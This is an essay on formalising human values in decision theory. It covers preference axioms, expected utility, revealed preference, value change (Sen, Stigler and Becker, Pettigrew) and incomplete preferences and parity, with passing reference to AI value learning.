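# Can human values be formalised? Modelling values that change and conflict

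## What it means to formalise values

Formalising a person's values means using logic or mathematics to describe what the person cares about, precisely enough that a stranger could use the description to work out which of two things the person would prefer. Economists do a version of this whenever they model a buyer. Philosophers do it to find out which combinations of wants are consistent, and some researchers in artificial intelligence do it because a machine meant to act on someone's values needs a description of them. All of them draw on decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. Its standard models describe a person whose wants stay the same while the model is in use, but people's wants change over a lifetime, conflict with each other at a single moment, and depend on circumstances.

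A preference here means wanting one option more than another, or wanting both equally. A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting, such as health or honesty, and can cite as a reason for a preference. For example, someone may prefer cycling to work over driving because they value health. The mathematics starts from preferences because comparisons are easier to write down than reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that preferences are not basic, since people construct them from values and reasons, often using concepts like beauty or humour that both describe a thing and evaluate it. That seems right as psychology, but preferences can still serve as a first layer of description.

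### Preferences and their axioms

The building block is weak preference. A commuter weakly prefers the train to the bus if she finds the train at least as good as the bus. She strictly prefers the train if, in addition, she does not find the bus at least as good as the train. And she is indifferent between two seats in the same carriage if she finds each at least as good as the other. With A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B":

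- A ≻ B (strict preference) means A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- A ∼ B (indifference) means A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Decision theorists then impose axioms, conditions that a set of preferences either meets or fails. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, if a commuter with transitive preferences likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, then she likes the train at least as much as driving. Completeness requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The commuter meets this condition if she can compare every pair among train, bus and car. She can be indifferent between two options and still meet it, but she fails it if she has no view on how they compare.

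Completeness gets harder to accept as the options become less alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a difficult case for transitivity. It describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the second with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she isn't. Defenders of transitivity answer that someone whose strict preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of trades and end up with what she started with.

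### Utility, and what the theorem leaves open

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes she likes better. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. These numbers represent only the order of her preferences, so averaging them doesn't show which of two gambles she prefers. Suppose one coin toss is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

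Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. A decision theorist would offer her a ticket that pays out a trip to Cardiff with some probability and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, then Bangkok has a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

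John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when this procedure is legitimate. They added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. By continuity, if B lies between A and C in someone's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. By independence, if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger gamble, with everything else in it unchanged, never makes the gamble worse. Their theorem is that a person's preferences over gambles meet all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents her as always preferring the gamble with the higher expected utility:

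EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ)

where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ in gamble L. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Any other function that does the job has the form a·u + b, with a positive, in the way that Fahrenheit readings relate to Celsius ones. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally well get 1, 4 and 5.

The theorem is a conditional, and it gives no reason to believe that people meet the axioms. Many do not. The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. One version uses a hundred tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, 34 tickets pay $2,400, or else 33 pay $2,500, and all the rest pay nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The first choice requires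 that

0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. People who choose this way do not seem foolish, either. They mind leaving with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure.

A proof about representation cannot settle whether people ought to satisfy the axioms. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. They think it constrains the judgements a person has but doesn't require her to have one about everything. The axioms also don't restrict what a person may want. Hausman (2023) points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people who consistently sought pain for themselves could satisfy the axioms as easily as people who pursued their own interests. Utility in this sense is a numerical record of how people rank things, not something they try to obtain.

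Because the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, the theorem provides no common unit for comparing how strongly two people feel about an outcome. Two travellers may rank every gamble identically even though one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. The same problem arises when values change, because the theorem provides no common unit for comparing a person at twenty with the same person at sixty.

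### Choices or states of mind

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, set out two accounts of what makes it true that someone has a preference. For a behaviourist, to talk about people's preferences is to describe patterns in what they do. The economists' version is revealed preference theory, in which preferring tea to coffee roughly means never picking coffee when tea is available. For a mentalist, a preference is a state of mind that combines with beliefs to cause the choice, and it is real even though, like an electron, it is not directly observed.

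This dispute is separate from any dispute about evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. An economist can use only choices as data and still hold that the choices are data about something else. Dietrich and List compare this to archaeology, where researchers use pots and pans to study how people lived.

Hausman argues against the behaviourist by pointing to choices based on false beliefs. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli too, because he wrongly thinks Vesuvio is closed. The two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has replied that one can describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Vesuvio is not among Tony's options. Hausman answers that an observer can then no longer tell from behaviour what either man chose, and that this description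 reintroduces beliefs, which are mental states. His answer looks decisive against a strict behaviourist. It is weaker against Thoma, who only wants to let economists leave the causes of choice unspecified, and they may not need to know those causes to predict purchases.

A record of someone's choices is not enough to model how values change and conflict. Suppose a woman who has ordered beef for years stops ordering it. She may have read that it is bad for her heart, stopped liking the taste, come to care about cattle, or started eating with a vegetarian friend. In the first case, she still wants to be healthy but has learned something about beef. In the second and third, her tastes or values have changed. In the last, perhaps only her company has changed. Her order history is the same in all four cases, but an account of value change has to tell them apart. Dietrich and List think investigators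 can often do this by also considering what people report about themselves and how they choose in new situations.

Conflict is a worse problem for the revealed-preference reading, which rules it out by definition. A person has to choose something, so if preferences are just choices, they are automatically complete, with every pair of options ranked. Yet someone who agonises between two jobs and finally takes one may never have judged it better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that when a choice is hard because the person has no preference, a machine trained on human choices cannot learn from that data what the person values. Choices can also misrepresent what people want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a psychological test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray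 with five treats and get the tray with two, despite understanding the rule, so inferring their preferences from their choices would suggest that they want fewer treats.

So we should treat preferences as mental states, and some economists accept this view in their own field too. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* argues that economic models need mental preferences as well as observed choices. This view doesn't require brain scans. Dietrich and List reject replacing mental states with neural processes, and for most purposes we can define a preference as whatever plays the right part in weighing options and moving a person to act.

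### Three difficulties and a checklist

Values change. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Benedick remarks that a man may love a meat when young and be unable to stand it when old, and it seems unlikely that such a change comes only from learning facts about meat.

Human values also conflict. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. A single ranking that puts the drug first leaves out the second desire, and one that puts abstinence first doesn't explain why the addict takes the drug.

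Preferences also depend on circumstances. In Hausman's example, someone prefers bread to cereal at breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. The standard solution is to rank bread when butter is available and bread when it isn't as separate options. This works, but it is hard to know how many circumstances to include. Whether Jack wants one scoop of ice cream or two depends on how much dinner he ate, the state of his stomach, his diet, and the risk to his suit. If every relevant circumstance is included, the options become complete states of the world, and Hausman concedes that nobody has a full ranking of those.

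Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values*, drew up a list of what a model of one person's values should manage. A good model, on this list, is:

1. useful for AI safety engineering, the requirement that arguably includes all the others;
2. psychologically realistic, making no predictions about behaviour that are demonstrably false;
3. testable;
4. functional, in that it explains how values drive behaviour, in enough detail to simulate;
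5. integrated with existing theories in fields such as moral psychology and neuroscience;
6. able to represent inner conflict and desires about desires, and how people resolve them;
7. able to represent values that change, and to predict how they would change after a given outcome;
8. able to extend existing values to new situations.

The first item matters mainly to engineers, and the next four would suit almost any model in psychology. The last three are harder to meet, and Sotala thinks utility functions do not clearly meet any of them. American property law illustrates the eighth. Landowners traditionally owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, presumably because owners lost little by it and everyone gained a new way to travel. Finding that compromise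 requires knowing why people cared about owning land, which a bare ranking of unlimited ownership above limited ownership does not show.

Sotala's objection under the seventh item is that a utility function does not change once someone has defined it. This is a fair objection to a ranking of meals or careers, but less obviously to a ranking of whole lives, where a single outcome can include loving a dish at twenty and hating it at sixty. Sotala also checked a 2015 model by Sezener against the list. The model treats a person as maximising the total reward from a single reward function, which a learning program infers from the person's actions. It had no place for inner conflict, assumed that the reward function was essentially unchanging, and offered no obvious way to reach new values.

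### Four things "formalise" can mean

People who disagree about whether values can be formalised are often asking for different things. In rising order of modesty, they may want:

1. A fixed ranking, one unchanging order of all outcomes from better to worse, usually in the form of a utility function.
2. A fixed rule of change. The ranking may move, but an unchanging rule leads from the person's ranking at one time, together with what happens to her, to her ranking at the next.
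3. A model open to revision, whose makers expect to rewrite any part of it, the rule of change included, when the person does something it cannot accommodate.
4. A description of what someone values, with no claim about what she or anybody else should value.

A fixed ranking requires strong assumptions. Hausman lists five behind the economists' version: preferences are complete, transitive, independent of context, stable over the period in question, and sufficient (given beliefs and constraints) to determine choice. He admits "counterexamples galore" to them. They can still be tolerable exaggerations for someone picking a car from a short list over a few weeks, but they become a problem when applied to all outcomes and a whole life. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, neoclassical economists standardly assume that preferences are stable and context-independent,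 and also use their satisfaction as the primary test of whether an outcome is good, so evidence against the assumption has caused great difficulty for their advice.

A rule of change requires much less constancy. It can hold for a woman whose ranking changes every day, as long as the changes follow a pattern. For example, if her liking for an activity grows by a set fraction each time she does it, the same rule applies however often her ranking changes. But the rule must be accurate about experiences she has not yet had.

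The case for settling for a revisable model rests partly on the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that "reasons do not come with previously assigned weights". In his view, people assign the weights as they decide. If so, a model written beforehand may lack the weights it needs, and its makers can only add them afterwards. Some proposals are less open to new values than they appear. Sotala describes a 2011 proposal by Dewey in which a machine is unsure which utility function is correct and averages over a pool of candidates. The machine cannot take into account a value that none of the candidates expresses until somebody enlarges the pool.

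Description can cover as much as the other three, but it carries no authority about which values should prevail. Someone could offer a fixed ranking, or a rule of change, purely as a description. Description comes last because it makes the weakest claim. For example, a psychologist can record exactly how strongly an addict wants the drug, and how strongly the same addict wants to stop wanting it, without taking a view on which desire should prevail.

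## Trying to keep one fixed ranking

Anyone who models a person with one fixed ranking of outcomes has to explain why people so often seem not to have one. The person may be responding to a difference between the options that the observer left out, or she may want the same things as before but have learned something new about how to get them. Both explanations are often true, so it makes sense to try them before concluding that someone's values have changed. But a sufficiently ingenious observer can make them fit anyone's choices.

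### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen devised the standard hard case, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, analyse in detail. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. She would like the apple, but she thinks it rude to take the last one, so she has nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Call having nothing x and the two apples y and z, and write C(S) for what she chooses from a menu S. Then:

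- C({x, y}) = {x}
- C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices break a condition called contraction consistency, or condition α, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. Anyone who chooses by a fixed ranking meets this condition, because an option that is at least as good as everything on the full menu is also at least as good as everything that remains. The guest takes y when x, y and z are all available but refuses it when only x and y are, so no ranking of the three fits both choices.

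The guest's behaviour is sensible, though, and the obvious repair is to describe her options more precisely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. She prefers taking an apple and leaving one to having nothing, and prefers having nothing to taking the last apple. This single ranking fits both her choices, and they no longer break contraction consistency, because the option she refuses from the short menu isn't on the long one.

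The same repair works for the Allais gambles, in which many people take a certain $2,400 in one choice and the riskier of two gambles in another. If "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing", one utility function can fit both choices.

The repaired ranking is odd because no single basket could ever offer the guest both her best option and her worst, so she could never choose between them. An economist who recognises only choices would struggle to say what her preference between them consists in. If preferences are mental states, there is no puzzle, because she would be glad to find a second apple in the basket.

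Bossert and Suzumura prefer to keep the options as they are and state the rule of manners separately. On their approach, the guest likes either apple better than nothing, however many apples there are. They add to that ranking a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that nobody may take from it. Here the list needs only one entry, taking y from {x, y}. The guest then picks the best option the list permits. In one respect this is the better description, because it records that she still wants the apple she turns down.

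### How much redescription is too much

Suppose an observer adds the whole menu to the description of every option. The guest now chooses between "an apple from a menu of two" and "nothing from a menu of two", and no option appears on more than one menu. Contraction consistency applies only when the same option appears on more than one menu, so every pattern of choices now satisfies it, even that of a guest who takes an apple only when the number of apples is prime.

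Redescribing the options can also remove violations of transitivity. A commuter might take the train over the bus, the bus over the car, and the car over the train. If we count "the train when the alternative is the bus" and "the train when the alternative is the car" as separate options, and do the same for the bus and the car, her three choices involve six options and never form a circle. The forbidden list has the same weakness. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu, so an observer could explain any choice by forbidding everything the person did not choose. They say they are not recommending arbitrary lists, but an observer who can always redescribe or forbid options learns nothing about a person by finding that she satisfies the axioms.

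Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. That seems right, and it raises the question of which outside considerations should count.

The philosopher John Broome's answer is that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. In his example, a man called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home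 after turning down Rome. Broome's rule permits this distinction because it is reasonable to mind being cowardly. It would not permit a distinction based only on which options were available.

This rule requires somebody to decide which differences justify a preference, and the axioms don't settle that. The rule may also be too strict for a modeller who only wants to describe people. If a guest cares whether the number of apples is prime, a model of her should include that preference, even if it seems silly to others. For description, it seems better to ask whether the person herself would cite the difference as a reason. This test is weaker than Broome's, but it still excludes differences that the observer needs and the person would not cite.

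### When the change is only new information

In another of Sen's cases, someone would accept tea at a distant acquaintance's house rather than stay at home. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person decides to stay at home. As with the apples, an extra option reverses the choice between the other two, but here the extra option is also evidence about the house.

Suppose the visitor gives a utility of 10 to tea in a house without cocaine, 5 to staying at home, and 0 to tea in a house where people take cocaine. If she is 90% confident that this house has no cocaine, tea has an expected utility of 9 and she goes. After the offer of cocaine, the expected utility of tea drops to 0 and she stays at home. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same before and after.

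Many preferences change over time only because beliefs change. Suppose someone offers a man one of two lottery tickets, and he doesn't care which. Then he learns that the left-hand ticket has won, and he wants that one very much. His new preference is a derived preference, because it depends on his preference for winning and his belief that the left-hand ticket wins. His preference for winning may itself derive from a preference for being rich. A fundamental preference is one that isn't derived in this way. In the lottery case, the utilities of winning and losing stay the same, and only the probabilities change.

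People probably have some fundamental preferences, which they don't hold for the sake of anything else. Otherwise, either each preference would rest on another without end, and no brain could store them all, or people would justify their preferences in a circle. In ordinary life, the justifications usually stop somewhere. A person who likes the smell of rain may be able to say what caused her to like it, but not what further aim it serves.

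Information can also change a fundamental preference, which makes the distinction between fundamental and derived preferences easy to misapply. For example, a sociable woman might receive a letter saying that a close friend has died, and afterwards have no wish to go to parties. The letter caused the change, but she has not learned that parties are duller than she thought, and her old preferences together with the news don't imply that she should avoid them. To show that a change is derived, an observer has to show that the new preference follows from the old ones and what the person learned, not just that she learned something first.

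### Stigler and Becker's unchanging tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next. They argued that people don't dispute tastes for the same reason they don't dispute the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year.

Their method was to change what the ranking ranks. People do not want market goods for their own sake, on this account. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Take a listener with the unchanging utility function

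U = U(M, Z)

where M is her appreciation of music and Z is everything else. How much appreciation she gets depends on the time she spends listening and on her skill as a listener, and her skill grows with past listening. As she gets better, each unit of appreciation costs her less time, so she chooses more of it. Her friends would say that she has come to like music more. Stigler and Becker would say that music has become cheaper for her.

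Heroin reverses the effect. The commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose each dose at first yields ten units of euphoria and a user takes two doses, for twenty units. Later each dose yields only five units, so euphoria costs twice as much. He cuts back to fifteen units, which now take three doses. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though his tastes have not changed. The result depends on his demand being inelastic, meaning that he cuts back proportionally less than the price rises.

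In fashion, the commodity is social distinction. People earn it by adopting early what others will soon approve of, and a coat stops conferring it once everyone owns one. Someone whose desire for distinction never changed would therefore keep buying different coats. This explains why fashion affects visible, short-lived goods. It affects furniture more than houses, and it doesn't affect car pistons. Stigler and Becker similarly treat advertising as something that changes buyers' beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for them, but not their tastes.

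They conceded that their thesis is a claim about the world that nobody could prove directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. Some of these are real predictions, such as that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should have little effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should have a large effect. They also complained, fairly, that opponents who can say "tastes changed" whenever a prediction fails can explain everything, and have no reason to look for the price or belief that was responsible.

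### The price of keeping tastes fixed

Heroin is an awkward example for models that hold tastes fixed. The drug interferes with the nervous system, and if preferences are mental states, they depend on the nervous system, so it would be surprising if years of heavy use left every fundamental preference intact. Healthy changes to the body, such as growing up and pregnancy, probably alter fundamental preferences too. Stigler and Becker's equations might still predict heroin sales well, but a model of someone's values must also describe correctly what that person wants.

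Bradley (2009) argues in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* that explanations with fixed tastes can be ad hoc too. To keep tastes fixed, an economist has to make assumptions about people's underlying beliefs, and these may be just as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace, with no more evidence behind them. This objection applies more strongly to some explanations than to others. A doctor can check whether a heroin user has built up a tolerance, but a desire for distinction is much harder to check for, because almost any purchase could count as an attempt to satisfy it.

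Bradley compares a model in which only information changes, one in which a person's prior beliefs can change too, and one in which fundamental desires can also change. The last contains the others as special cases. A model with changeable tastes is therefore more general than Stigler and Becker's, although they said that no other approach came close to theirs in generality. They can reasonably claim that their model is simpler, but it becomes less simple each time they add a hidden commodity.

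Dietrich and List (2011) object that the standard approach leaves out changes in preference that come from experience or psychology rather than from information. In later work they describe a general method for avoiding such changes, which is to divide the options finely enough for a fixed ranking to cover them and then attribute every apparent change to learning. They grant that this can often be done, but the person in the model then needs beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely divided options, which is unlike any real mind. This seems to me the most serious of the replies, because it applies even if the method fits the behaviour. Their own alternative replaces the fixed ranking with a rule for how preferences change when different reasons come to motivate the person.

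Sometimes it is easy to keep one fixed ranking. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks on Monday what to deliver on Friday, the answer is obviously chocolate. One ranking covers the whole week because the person always wants the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that gives it changes.

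Pettigrew's character Aneri is harder to accommodate. She is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and she expects that police work would make her value conformity much more. The most natural way to give her one fixed ranking is to say that she always wants whatever she endorses at the time. This keeps the ranking fixed, but only because "whatever she endorses" refers to different things as her values change.

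It also has the strange consequence that she should join the police if police work would suit her later values even slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones, no matter how much her values would have to change. Pettigrew objects that this ignores what she values now, and wonders what valuing something could amount to if a person would give it up so easily.

### Values as beliefs about what is valuable

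Someone who still wants a fixed ranking can locate it outside the person. Suppose that one set of values is objectively correct, and that what we call a person's values are really her opinions about it. When she changes her values, she has changed her mind about a matter of fact, and the correct ranking has stayed the same all along. Pettigrew writes her utility for a situation s as

U(s) = Σ P(OU) · OU(s)

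where OU stands for each utility function that might be the correct one, and P(OU) is her credence, or degree of belief, that it is.

Effie is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She is evenly divided between a view on which being a soldier is worth 9 and a view on which it is worth 1. Civilian life is worth 5 on both. So enlisting is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to her, and she is indifferent. She expects that by thirty she will be 90% confident in one of the two views, and she thinks it is equally likely to be either. Enlisting will then be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her, and civilian life will still be worth 5.

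Effie satisfies the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires a person's present credence in any claim X to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

P(X) = Σ P(Pᵢ will be my credences) · Pᵢ(X)

For instance, someone who is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 70% confident now. The rationale is that her later self will know more. In Effie's case, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 gives her present credence of 0.5 in each view. Averaging her later valuations of enlisting, 8.2 and 1.8, likewise gives her present valuation of 5, so she doesn't have to choose between her present values and her future ones. Pettigrew proves that this holds for anyone who satisfies the principle, provided she also thinks that how the world will turn out doesn't depend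 on which values are correct.

A person who satisfies the Reflection Principle cannot expect her opinions to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she would already have moved. Yet people often know which way their values are heading, sometimes because their judgement is going to get worse. Somebody who has just taken psilocybin may know that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space, but he shouldn't start believing it now. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker principle, which requires people to defer only to later credences that will be rational and reached by a rational process. Under this principle, Fernando, who expects to drift irrationally towards favouring his children over charity, can disregard his later opinion.

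Fernando's partner, Franklin, has to choose now whether his pension scheme will give 10% of his pension to health charities, 10% to educational charities, or nothing to either. He currently prefers health to education and education to nothing. Having watched relatives and acquaintances grow older, he expects to put education first by the time he retires. He thinks both rankings are reasonable, as is the gradual change from one to the other. He doesn't expect to learn anything new about schools or hospitals before then.

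Even on the weaker principle, Franklin ought to put education first today. But if his present opinion is reasonable and his later one will be no better informed, he seems to have no reason to give it up early. Pettigrew supports this with a case that doesn't involve values. Suppose the evidence about a stock-market crash makes any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 rational. An analyst starts at 0.45 and drifts up to 0.46 over two hours in which she learns nothing. Starting at 0.45 was not a mistake, even if she knew beforehand that she would drift.

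Both examples work only if the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion, which some philosophers deny. Those philosophers would have to say that at least one of Franklin's two orderings is a mistake. I find that hard to believe about health and education, but easier about stock markets.

Franklin's case is a counterexample to the Reflection Principle as a general rule, but someone who believes in objective values can still say that Franklin should treat his later opinion as evidence and give it weight according to its reliability. Pettigrew borrows an example in which ten people judge whether a series of hypotheses are true. Nine always agree and are always right, while the odd one out changes unpredictably. A member of the group who judges a hypothesis true should be 90% confident in it. If she then asks one of the others at random and hears the opposite, her confidence should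 fall to 50%, because she and the person she asked are now equally likely to be the odd one out. Franklin could reason like this if he knew how often older people are right about charities, but nobody knows that, because nobody has an independent way to check the answers.

Pettigrew's main objection is that this approach needs far too many facts about value. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But one correct utility function would also require a fact about whether health matters more than education, and by exactly how much, which Pettigrew finds extremely implausible.

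He also points out that people with different beliefs are all trying to find the truth. If one person decides for a group after carefully weighing everybody's evidence, the others have no grounds to call it unfair, but they may well have grounds if she decides by her own values after merely noting theirs. People with different values don't seem to be looking for the same right answer.

An older, more technical objection comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Many people think he proved that desires cannot simply match beliefs about what is good, at least within standard Bayesian decision theory. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson show that his argument relied on an assumption inconsistent with the standard version of that theory. So Lewis did not settle the question, although Bradley and Stefánsson themselves refute some versions of the idea that desires match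 beliefs about what is good.

### Signs that a fixed ranking has failed

If the woman who stopped ordering beef did so because she read that it was bad for her heart, a fixed ranking should still fit her choices. We could test this by telling her that the research was wrong. If health was her only reason, she should want beef again.

If someone changes what she eats and says she has come to care about cattle, she may have only just learned how farmers treat them, in which case her ranking could have stayed the same. But she may have known for years and only recently begun to mind. An observer could still keep her ranking fixed by assuming she has some hidden new belief about cattle. That assumption explains nothing if the only evidence for the belief is the change in her meals.

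Splitting the options into beef before her fortieth birthday and beef after it would be equally empty, unless she could name something about the birthday that gave her a reason. Saying that she has always wanted to eat whatever she approves of eating would be empty too. If she knew years ahead how her attitude would change, thought both attitudes reasonable and expected no new facts, she was in Franklin's position, and learning does not explain why she stopped eating beef.

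## Representing values that cannot be fully ranked

Someone whose values never change may still be unable to rank her options. Suppose a graduate has job offers from a law firm and an orchestra. After months of thought, she knows as much about each as she is likely to learn, and she doesn't find either one better. A model with a single ranking can put law first, put music first, or make her indifferent, but a simple test suggests that she isn't indifferent either.

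### Small improvements

Suppose the orchestra adds $1,000 a year to its offer. The graduate prefers the new offer to the old one. If she had been indifferent between law and the old offer, the extra money should have tipped the balance, and she should now prefer music. Yet she may well be as undecided as before. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Applied to the graduate, it runs:

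1. Neither law nor music is better than the other.
2. Improved music is better than music.
3. Improved music is not better than law.
4. So law and music were not equally good.

The last step assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. This is a form of transitivity, and the example of the thousand cups of coffee is a reason to doubt it. But that example depends on differences too small to taste, whereas the graduate notices the $1,000 and wants it.

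Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses much the same test to define a preferential gap, where someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. At least some small changes to the options do not remove a gap, while any small change for the worse ends indifference. He points out that without this difference, it would be hard to find any practical reason to distinguish preferential gaps from indifference.

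### A set of utility functions

Two utility functions can describe the graduate's preferences even though a single one cannot. Suppose each function represents one way she weighs her concerns. The cautious one gives most weight to security, and the artistic one to using her talents. Both count extra money as a benefit.

| Option | Cautious | Artistic |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 5 |
| Music | 6 | 9 |
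| Improved music | 7 | 10 |

The model counts one option as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both functions. Music with the raise scores higher than music without it on both, so she prefers it. Law scores 10 to music's 6 on the cautious function but 5 to music's 9 on the artistic one, so the model leaves them unranked. The raise increases music's scores to 7 and 10, which still leaves law and music unranked. A raise worth four points on each function would rank music above law, because music would then equal law on the cautious function and beat it on the artistic one.

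The same method works for gambles. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory survives without completeness. His version used one function, which gives higher numbers to whatever the person prefers. But it also gives numbers to options she can't rank, so nobody could work out from it where her gaps are. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this by using a set of functions. If someone's preferences over gambles are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any gambles L and M,

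L ≽ M if and only if EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U

where EUᵤ is expected utility according to the function u. If all the functions in U rank gambles in the same way, her preferences are complete and the ordinary theorem applies.

Gustafsson recounts Aumann's example of someone who prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. Suppose two utility functions both give tea 10 and cocoa 5, but one gives coffee 0 and the other gives it 3. The gamble beats cocoa when the chance of coffee is below 50% on the first function and below about 71% on the second. Between those figures she has a preferential gap, so an investigator who adjusted the probability to find her point of indifference would find a range instead.

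Some people's preferences have more gaps than others'. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of how incomplete someone's preferences are, and ways of eliciting them that give people an incentive to answer truthfully.

The two functions do not need a common scale. If we multiplied every cautious score by ten, they would still agree and disagree about the same pairs. Values with no common measure, the kind that interested the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, can therefore still support some preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incommensurable options, which no single unit can measure, from incomparable ones, which a person's preferences leave unranked.

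### Four explanations of a gap

The philosopher Donald Regan thinks one career must be better or the two must be equally good, even if nobody can tell which. On his view, the cautious and artistic functions are different guesses at a single correct ranking.

Chang answers with the case of a woman who finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tried the drinks and is the authority on how they taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. Chang also imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, so anyone who calls it a mistake should explain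 why careful people so often make it.

The answer about taste seems decisive for drinks. It is less so for careers, because the graduate can't sample forty years of each.

John Broome suggests that the difficulty in ranking careers comes from vagueness. "Better career" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and each utility function is one acceptable way of making the phrase precise. "Improved music is better than music" is true however we make it precise, but "law is better than music" is true on one function and false on the other, so on Broome's view it is neither true nor false.

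Joseph Raz holds that the claim is false, as are the claims that music is better and that the two are equally good. In his view, the careers are incomparable, and no amount of thought will change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples of gaps that nobody can resolve include choosing whether to destroy the pyramids at Giza or let the giant panda go extinct. Some moral dilemmas may be like this, and logicians have built separate systems for conflicting duties.

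Chang herself thinks the careers may be on a par. Parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. She argues for it using Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a hopeless painter, whom we can easily compare with Mozart, and improves him in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative.

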